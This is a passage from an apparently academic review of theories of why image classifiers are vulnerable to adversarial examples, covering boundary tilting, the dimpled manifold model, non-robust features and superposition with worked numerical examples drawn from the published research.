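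| t | Scores of class A | Errors | ℓ2 margin of (1, 0) | Angle between the weights and the x₁ axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.99 to 1.01 | none | 0.71 | 45° |
| 10 | 0.9 to 1.1 | none | 0.0995 | 84° |
| 99 | 0.01 to 1.99 | none | 0.0101 | 89° |

The margin is 1/√(1 + t²), so raising t tilts the boundary towards the data. This doesn't change the label of any real input, so no test on ordinary data would distinguish t = 0 from t = 10. At t = 10, the point on the boundary nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.990, −0.099). An attacker can reach it by barely changing x₁, which determines the class, and moving x₂ about ten times further from zero than it ever is in the data.

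Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an input the label of the class whose average is closer. They reflect the average of class A in the classifier's boundary to get a mirror image, whose score has the same size and the opposite sign. Under the nearest-centroid classifier, the mirror image is exactly the average of class B. They define the adversarial strength as

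arctan(distance from the mirror image to B's average / distance from the mirror image to A's average)

With t = 10, the mirror image of (1, 0) is about (0.98, −0.20). It lies 1.99 from B's average and 0.199 from A's, so the ratio is 10 and the strength is 84°. The angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier is also 84°. Tanay and Griffin prove that the strength equals this angle whenever the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class averages.

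Real data vary a little in almost every direction, so tilting the boundary usually lowers accuracy, but the loss can be tiny. If the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, turning the weight vector from 9° to 81° away from the first direction, towards the second, changes only 0.2% of the classifier's labels.

### What makes a classifier tilt

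Low variance lets the boundary tilt with little effect on how the data is classified, but it doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, as with their half-noise images. We can illustrate this by adding two stray training inputs to the example, one of class A at (−0.05, 0.01) and one of class B at (0.05, −0.01). No boundary with t = 0 can classify both correctly, even if it shifts left or right, but a boundary with any t above 5 can. Fitting every training example therefore requires a tilt of at least 79°. Regularisation penalises large weights, so leaving the stray inputs misclassified can give a lower total loss than fitting them.

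They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST with linear support vector machines at seven levels of regularisation. The angle was about 4° at the strongest level and 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels, so some tilt improves accuracy. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights came to look like random noise. These weights lay mostly in directions of low variance but never extended into directions with no variance, since tilting there can't help fit any training image.

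The penalty works only if it applies to the weights on the original pixels. Suppose the designer first divides x₂ by 0.01, so that it varies as much as x₁. A tilt of t = 10 then needs a weight of only 0.1 on the rescaled value, so its squared penalty falls from 100 to 0.01. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each MNIST pixel in this way, the angle was about 86°, even with the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. When they rescaled along the directions of variation instead, the angle was 90°, and a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change a label.

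Tanay and Griffin suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks also come from overfitting, through some nonlinear equivalent of tilting. Their rescaling results fit this poorly, because they show that a classifier can be extremely tilted without generalising badly. The two rescaled classifiers were the most tilted of all, but their error rates on new digits, 1.2% and 1.5%, were slightly lower than that of the best classifier without rescaling.

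### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a version of this view for neural networks. They picture the data manifold as a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with training images of two classes scattered across it. They argue that training produces a boundary almost parallel to the sheet, dipping just below the images of one class and rising just above those of the other, rather than one that cuts vertically through the sheet and winds between the images.

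A network's random starting weights put the boundary above or below the sheet. Training then moves the boundary near each misclassified image towards the sheet and past the image. The boundary first moves close to the sheet everywhere and later forms shallow dimples around the images. In a network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into two groups, the average distance from the images to the boundary fell during the early passes through the training data and then stayed roughly constant, as this account predicts.

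The shallow dimples depend on a steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet. Let z be the height above the sheet, h(x) the height of the boundary over an image x, and G the gradient's size. The score is then

G(z − h(x))

Images on the sheet have z = 0, so an image gets a score of 1 if the boundary passes 1/G below it. With G = 100, a dimple 0.01 deep is enough, so an attacker has to move the image only 0.01 to cross the boundary. The perturbation contains nothing recognisable from the other class because it moves the image away from all real images, not towards images of that class.

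Shamir and colleagues argue from intuition, without proof, that training produces steep gradients because steep gradients let the boundary bend gently. But the score on the sheet must still switch from 1 to −1 over the same distance between two neighbouring images of different classes, however large G is. So a gentler boundary doesn't obviously give the network an easier function to learn.

### Splitting perturbations along and across the manifold

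The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into k numbers and reconstruct it from them. Changing each number slightly gives k directions along the manifold. They split ℓ2 perturbations from PGD into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them, and also ran attacks restricted to one kind of direction.

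| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold directions, out of all n | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of the perturbation / length of its part along the manifold | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random perturbation | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the effect on the logits from the part along the manifold | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Perturbation needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
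| Perturbation needed across the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

Attacks restricted to directions perpendicular to the data manifold needed perturbations almost no larger than unrestricted attacks did, so the directions along the manifold contribute little. But a random perturbation is also nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional region, and the adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular than random ones only on CIFAR-10.

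The other rows add less evidence than they seem to, because all these rows measure much the same thing. If a network is nearly linear over such short distances and the perturbation follows the gradient, the part along the manifold should contribute a share of the effect equal to one divided by the square of the first ratio. That gives 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured shares. The attack along the manifold should need a perturbation longer by a factor of the first ratio, which also roughly matches the measurements. Per direction, the networks are about as sensitive across the manifold as along it, except on MNIST, where they are less sensitive across it. The directions across the manifold dominate because there are 23 to 48 times as many of them, and an aligned perturbation adds up their contributions.

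This still supports a modest version of the view, since a classifier sensitive only to the ways real images vary would hardly respond to changes in other directions. But the manifold estimates are rough. The autoencoder's copy of a CIFAR-10 image was on average 7.9 away from the original, while the boundary was only about 0.3 away.

Shamir and colleagues got clearer results from artificial images. They generated each image's 3,072 values from 128 numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. With two curved mappings, the adversarial steps were 33 and 18 times as long as their components along the manifold, compared with 4.9 times for a random step. With a linear mapping, the ratio was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely along the manifold. They attribute this to the fact that a flat boundary separates these classes perfectly well, so dimples would bring no advantage.

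### Weights that training never changes

A different mechanism can leave a network sensitive in unused directions even when the data are flat. Suppose a pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The training gradient for each first-layer unit's weights is a multiple of the input image, so the gradient for the weight on that pixel is always zero. The weight keeps its random starting value, which has no effect until an attacker brightens the pixel.

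Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, generalise this to data that lie in a flat subspace and leave q of the n directions unused. Their network has m ReLU units in one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights into those units. Each of these weights starts as a random number with variance 1/n. If k units are active on an input, the part of the input gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

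√(kq / (2mn))

For example, if half the units are active and the data leave 90% of the directions unused, this gradient has length 0.47. Training has little effect once every score is well on the correct side, because the loss is then almost flat. If the gradient stayed constant, an attacker could bring a score of 5 to zero by moving the input a distance of about 11, which is small compared with the length of 388 for an input of 150,528 values with a typical size of 1.

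A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation in the unused directions changes the label. The perturbation's length is proportional to the score, and its direction is the same for every input in the subspace, apart from its sign. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units. With 150,528 input dimensions, 90% of them unused, it applies to networks with at most about 200 hidden units.

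An experiment on a three-layer network supports the mechanism. Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST to 32 dimensions and trained networks whose first-layer weights were initialized smaller than usual. Unrestricted attacks and attacks in the unused directions then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the 32 dimensions were hardly affected. Because they varied the starting weights, this is better evidence of a cause than measuring the angle of finished perturbations.

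Regularisation should help too, because it multiplies the otherwise untrained weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. But the effect can be negligible in practice. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink these weights by only 1%. Shrinking them to the level at which Melamed and colleagues guarantee a small gradient would take about 3.7 million steps. The artificial-image experiments used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, which would shrink the untrained weights by 98% in 20,000 steps. This may be why the perturbations for flat artificial data stayed almost entirely along the manifold, when the theorem would otherwise predict a large component across it.

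Real datasets usually vary at least slightly in every direction. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance, but the remaining 5% lies in the others, so training changes the weights in those directions too. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to curved manifolds.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models that process both images and text are vulnerable in the directions that an inner layer's weight matrix amplifies least. These need not be the directions in which the data vary least, because amplification depends only on the weights.

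### Small weights and fragile networks

Training can also produce a fragile network when the data use every direction. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems had shown that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training leads it towards a solution whose weights are small relative to its scores. Vardi and colleagues showed that keeping the weights small in this way can conflict with robustness.

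In their example, there are n training inputs, each with a single nonzero value, √n, in a different position. Half the inputs are positive and half negative. Two networks with one hidden unit per input both give every positive input a score of 1 and every negative input a score of −1:

- In the robust network, each unit has a weight of 2/√n on its own input value and a constant of −1, so it is active only near its own input. Changing a label takes a perturbation of at least √n/2.
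- In the fragile network, each weight is 1/√n and the constants are zero. Every training input now lies exactly at the point where all the other units switch on.

The squares of the hidden units' weights and constants add up to n + 4 in the robust network and 1 in the fragile one, so the pressure towards small weights favours the fragile one. An attacker can fool the fragile network on a positive input by adding 4/√n to each of the n/2 values that belong to negative inputs. Each negative unit then lowers the score by 4/n, and together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has a length of 2.8 for any n. Fooling the robust network would require a length of at least 50 when n = 10,000.

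The general theorem covers only training inputs, and only about √n of them if they are random. In experiments with up to n^1.5 random inputs, a single short perturbation, with its sign flipped for one of the classes, still changed the labels of at least 92% of the inputs. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to new inputs. Their data form k clusters whose centres have length √n and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs well, but a perturbation of length proportional to √(n/k) fools it. Another network of the same type would be equally accurate and withstand perturbations of length √n/8. The trained network becomes easier to fool as the number of clusters grows, because a perturbation can combine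 small shifts along the directions of all the cluster centres.

These theorems explain why training may miss robust solutions, but the mechanism isn't boundary tilting. The perturbation is a sum of training inputs or cluster centres, so it lies entirely in directions that the data use. If both classes have the same number of clusters, it points from one class's average to the other's. A linear classifier with weights in that direction has an adversarial strength of zero by Tanay and Griffin's measure, yet Frei and colleagues point out that it is fragile when there are many clusters.

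### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

The attack on the two concentric spheres found errors without leaving the spheres, so adversarial examples need not lie off the data manifold. Those data were artificial, however. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for adversarial examples on the manifold using images of letters, digits, clothing and faces.

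They first confirmed that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. One of their datasets consists of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula, so they could compute the closest legitimate letter to any altered image. For adversarial examples from PGD, the closest letter was almost always the original image, so the perturbations pointed almost straight off the manifold. As with the autoencoder measurements, a random perturbation would do nearly the same, because the transformations account for very few of the 784 dimensions.

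To stay on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the numbers from which a generator produces an image instead of changing its pixels. For the fonts they used the known formula, and for the other datasets they trained a separate generator for each class so that the true class wouldn't change. This matters because an attack along the manifold can easily produce a real member of the other class. When Shamir and colleagues attacked a 7 along the manifold, the result looked like a 9 to people as well, so it wasn't an adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues did find adversarial examples on all their datasets, with recognisable changes such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and some from the trained generators were probably slightly off the true manifold.

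Defenders of the off-manifold view can reply that on-manifold adversarial examples are a different phenomenon. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these are essentially ordinary generalisation errors, mistakes on images that could have appeared in the test set, and that training on them makes a network more accurate. In their experiments, increasing the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 made the networks generalise better but didn't change their robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. This supports treating the two kinds of example separately. It also counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes deep networks' adversarial examples, because more training data should have reduced overfitting and made the networks more robust.

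## The view that perturbations carry patterns that predict the label

More training data didn't make the networks of Stutz and colleagues harder to fool, possibly because a network's sensitivity to small changes is part of what makes it accurate. On this fourth view, real images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and training for accuracy teaches a network to use them. An adversarial perturbation then works by overwriting the faint pattern of the true class with that of another class.

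### Many weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with an artificial task. The class y is either 1 or −1. Each input contains one strong clue, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. The sign of a single clue matches the class only 51.2% of the time. If the classifier averages all 10,000, the shift towards the true class is still 0.03, but the noise shrinks from 1 to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The shift is now three times the noise, so the sign of the average matches the class 99.87% of the time.

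An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak clue by 0.06 away from the true class. This moves the average from 0.03 towards the true class to 0.03 away from it. The noise in the average stays at 0.01, so the classifier is wrong 99.87% of the time, even though each clue has changed by only 6% of its own noise. If the changes had random signs, they would typically move the average by 0.0006 and hardly affect accuracy.

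Summing the clues therefore makes the classifier accurate, but it also lets an attacker's small changes to them add up. The linear view requires the score to be small compared with the sum of the absolute weights but doesn't explain why it would be. Here the score is small because each clue is so weak. The absolute weights add up to 1, while the typical score is 0.03.

No training method can remove the conflict in this task. After the attack, the weak clues of a class A input look exactly like those of an ordinary class B input. If the strong clue still points to A, the input looks like a member of B with a misleading strong clue. Genuine B inputs of this kind make up 5% of B, so a classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore give the label B to at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them. Tsipras and colleagues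 prove that such a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, for any budget below 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak clues are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04), adversarial training makes a linear support vector machine use only the strong clue, while ordinary training gives it over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST, where a linear classifier that used only the input values most correlated with the label was fairly robust after ordinary training. Adding less correlated values made it more accurate but less robust.

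After the attack, only the strong clue still indicates the true class. The example therefore assumes that people judge by the strong clue and ignore the weak ones.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each input. It is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative. In the weak-clues example, with a budget of 0.06, the averages are:

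| Feature | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong clue | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak clue | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| The average of 10,000 weak clues | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for the first column, so it favours the average of the weak clues over the strong one.

A feature can be useful and non-robust even if it depends on only a few input values. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes that follow bell curves with opposite means and the same spread. If the input values are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one value has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The first value alone gives the right class 84% of the time, while the second alone is wrong only about once in 3.5 million inputs. Their weights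 are 1 and 500, and an average input is only 0.052 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. By Tanay and Griffin's measure, this boundary is tilted by about 87°, but the tilt comes from real information rather than overfitting. That may be why Tanay and Griffin's rescaled MNIST classifiers were so tilted and still generalised well.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for useful, non-robust features in the linear task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh split the images into their principal directions of variation. The finest-grained directions were individually less robust and less useful, but adding many of them together, each with the sign that agreed with the label, produced a useful, non-robust feature, much as in the weak-clues model.

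Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition, although its fragile part predicts nothing. To support the view, an experiment has to show that the part an attacker changes itself predicts the label.

### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network had almost the same activations as for the training image. They gave the result the training image's label. The new image should contain the features the robust network uses, while anything else comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the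 procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on each set, measured on unmodified test images and under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
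| Ordinary, on images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made ordinary training produce a much more robust network. This counts against explanations based on the architecture or the training method alone, since both were standard. The filtering lost much of the robustness, partly because real test images differ from filtered ones. At ε = 0.25, the network kept 62.5% accuracy on filtered images it had not seen.

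Researchers disagree about how much robustness the filtering adds. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. But *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that networks trained on "robust" features remain highly fragile under stronger attacks.

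### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then used targeted PGD to perturb each training image until the network gave it a chosen wrong label. They stored each perturbed image under that label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original images with incorrect labels. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

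They chose each image's target class, which became its wrong label, either at random or by taking the class after the original one in the list. Under the second rule, if cats come before deer, every image that looks like a cat is labeled "deer". They limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

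| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for fixed targets is more striking because the visible content of the training images is misleading. A network that learned from that content would call every cat a deer and get almost no test images right. The trained network gave 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images their correct class, compared with 10% for guessing. It gave only 16.2% the next class, which is the one the visible content would have taught it to choose. It must have learned what deer look like mainly from the faint patterns that the attack had added to pictures of cats.

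When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network assigned 5.8% of test images to their correct class and 65.5% to the next class. Perturbations this small rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they contained few patterns from the target class for a new network to learn.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the mislabelled-data result with their own code, and that no replication attempt failed.

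The comments are mostly about what the result means. Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation can also strengthen robust features a little, for instance by making a picture slightly greener when the target is "frog". With random targets, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so a network can learn something from even this faint cue. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed version. The fixed version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

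Another objection is that the perturbations may not be needed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it was 63.1% accurate, ran it on the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A network trained on those labels recognised 91% of MNIST digits. In Wallace's view, the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the mislabelled-data experiment is a special case of this.

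Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the information passed on is the first network's features, which can help a new network classify real images only if they predict real labels. They also cite a result of Nakkiran's that Wallace's account can't explain.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task from different random weights. At each step, the attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong label together with the other ten networks' average loss for the true label. Adding patterns that all the networks have learned would raise the second loss, so the attack avoids them. It succeeded on 98.6% of images with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 99.6% for PGD, but the perturbations almost never fooled newly trained networks.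 Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks. The table shows how the retrained networks labelled clean test images.

| Perturbations in the training set | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned only to match the visible content to the wrong labels. The first network agreed with the labels in both kinds of dataset, so its agreement doesn't ensure that a new network learns about real images. The perturbations must also contain patterns that help predict the labels of real images. PGD's perturbations do, although under ℓ∞ the new network relied more on the visible content than on the added patterns.

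The same results show that useful patterns aren't necessary for fooling a network. Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was enough to alter this network's answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting therefore causes the vulnerability here, as it does in Tanay and Griffin's noisy variant of the half-noise images.

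Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they never claimed that adversarial examples all come from useful features, or that the dataset alone causes them. They claim that even if faults such as overfitting were removed, networks would still be vulnerable as long as they used non-robust features. The experiments support that claim, but Nakkiran's attack implies that a network could also be vulnerable without using those features.

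### Whether people can detect the patterns

This account's claim that non-robust features seem meaningless only because people don't use them may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance, so some of what the network responds to is visible to people who look for it. But asking people to guess a computer's answer from a list of options encourages them to search for faint resemblances, which they can do without doubting what the picture shows. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that perturbations change how people themselves classify an image.

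### Traces of every pattern in the weights

In the weak-clues task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied a task where a network can be both, and asked why ordinary training fails to find one. Each image combines a few patterns, about k, from a dictionary of d perpendicular ones. Each pattern present usually has a strength of about 1/√k and a random sign, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of these signed strengths.

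Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns this task almost perfectly by ordinary training. Many of its hidden units come to respond mainly to one pattern each, but they also pick up a trace of every other pattern. These traces, which Allen-Zhu and Li call dense mixtures, arise because each step of gradient descent moves a unit's weights in the direction that best matches the label on average, and every pattern in the dictionary matches the label slightly. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises the outcome as one pattern at a strength of order 1, plus all the others at a strength of order k/d.

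A rough calculation shows why the traces matter only under attack. Let d be 1,000,000 and k be 145, with one hidden unit per pattern and all constants set to 1. Each pattern in an image has a strength of 0.083, the whole image has length 1, and the score is typically about 1. Each trace has a strength of only 0.000145.

- On a clean image, a unit's traces respond to 145 patterns with mixed signs. They add only about 0.00015 to its input, which is negligible next to 0.083.
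- The attacker uses a perturbation of length 0.083 that shifts all 1,000,000 patterns against the label. Each shifts by only 0.000083, but the traces add them all up and change the unit's input by 0.012.
- This is too little to switch on the units whose patterns are absent, because each unit has a threshold of about 0.04. But it affects all 145 active units in the same direction, so the score changes by about 1.7 and the label flips.

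Without the traces, the same perturbation would change the score by only about 0.012. Adversarial training removes most of the traces and leaves the main patterns in place, which Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. They saw signs of this in a real network, a ResNet-34 that had already learned CIFAR-10. When they trained it adversarially, most units' weights kept nearly the same direction, but robust accuracy rose from zero to above 42%.

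In this theory, the attacker's perturbation predicts the label because it combines every pattern according to its relation to the class, which is consistent with the view of Ilyas and colleagues. But the network can classify accurately without the traces, so its vulnerability comes from how it was trained. More data would not help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited training examples and a penalty on large weights. The theory also supports part of the linear view. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no linear classifier can be robust on this task, because only a nonlinear unit can filter out a signal below a threshold.

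### Later challenges and tests

Gao and colleagues go further and attribute the vulnerability entirely to the network. Their simplest example has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. The points are about √(2d) apart, or 141 when d is 10,000, so a classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand any perturbation shorter than about 70. A linear network can also fit these points, giving each a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for all the others. Each label's score then depends only on the part of its point that is orthogonal to all the other points. That part typically has a length of about 1, compared with 100 for the whole point, so a perturbation a few units long can change the label.

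Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. They argue that a seemingly non-robust feature may be a small part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would also damage the robust feature. The example shows that a network can be fragile even when the classes are far apart and the data contain plenty of robust evidence. It doesn't explain the mislabelled-data experiment, in which a new network learned from the perturbations to classify images it had never seen.

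Later work has tried to specify how robust and non-robust features differ. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises a theory by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li in which robust features are stronger and non-robust ones are weaker but more numerous, as in the weak-clues model. Elimadi built this difference into artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, then trained a small network to reconstruct all 100 from 20 hidden values. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training made it drop none at two of those levels.

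This is what the theory predicts, but the test was easy. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so losing a weak feature added about 1/900 as much to the squared error as losing a strong one. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature. The task also had no labels, so it couldn't test whether the dropped features were useful for classification.

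## The view that features packed into too few dimensions interfere

The network in Elimadi's experiment had to store 100 features in 20 hidden values. Large networks have a similar shortage. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of 512 values. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to link superposition to adversarial examples. On this fifth view, a perturbation slightly activates many unrelated features, and because the features overlap, their effects add up on the feature that decides the label.

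### How overlaps add up

A layer with m units outputs m numbers, which define a point in m-dimensional space. Suppose the layer represents each feature, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction vᵢ of length 1 in that space. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's output h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read the strength of feature j by computing

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i)

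The first term is the true strength of feature j, and the rest is interference. The overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

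Small overlaps do little harm when the data are sparse, meaning that most features are absent from any one input. Suppose 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If an ordinary image contains two of them, each with strength 0.5, they add 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the target's reading. A ReLU unit that first subtracts 0.2 turns this into zero, so the interference doesn't reach later layers. If all 100 features were present with that strength, they would add 5 and make the reading useless.

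An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.05 each. No single change is noticeable, but together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's reading, which is well above the threshold. The network responds as if the target were present, although the target's true strength is still zero. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead. Changes with random signs would typically shift the reading by only about 0.05.

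How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on the norm. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, pushing the target feature directly adds only 0.05 to its reading, a tenth of the 0.5 that the overlaps add. Under an ℓ2 budget, the 100 small pushes have a combined length of 0.5, and a direct push of that length would also add 0.5. The best ℓ2 attack combines the two and gains a factor of √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4, over either alone. But a direct push changes the target feature itself and may therefore change the true class, while the overlaps let an attacker change the feature's reading without changing the feature.

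### Superposition in small networks

Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of features into fewer hidden values and reconstruct it through a ReLU layer. With five features and two hidden values, a network trained on dense data stored only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

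Without superposition, the weights that link the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, …). Superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers, which an attacker can exploit. These numbers would remain even with unlimited data, because superposition would still be the best solution for sparse features.

Elhage and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm of their attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient descent worked poorly on very sparse data, where the ReLU units were off 99% of the time, so they derived the best attack on each output algebraically and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability correlated closely with the number of features per dimension.

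A short calculation suggests why. If M directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared weights from the inputs to any one output sum to M/m. Ignoring the ReLU, the largest squared error that an ℓ2 attack of fixed size can cause in that output is therefore proportional to M/m, the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on increasingly sparse data, ranging from every feature appearing in every input to each feature appearing 10% of the time. They attacked the networks with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. As sparsity increased, the networks stored more features per dimension and generally became more vulnerable.

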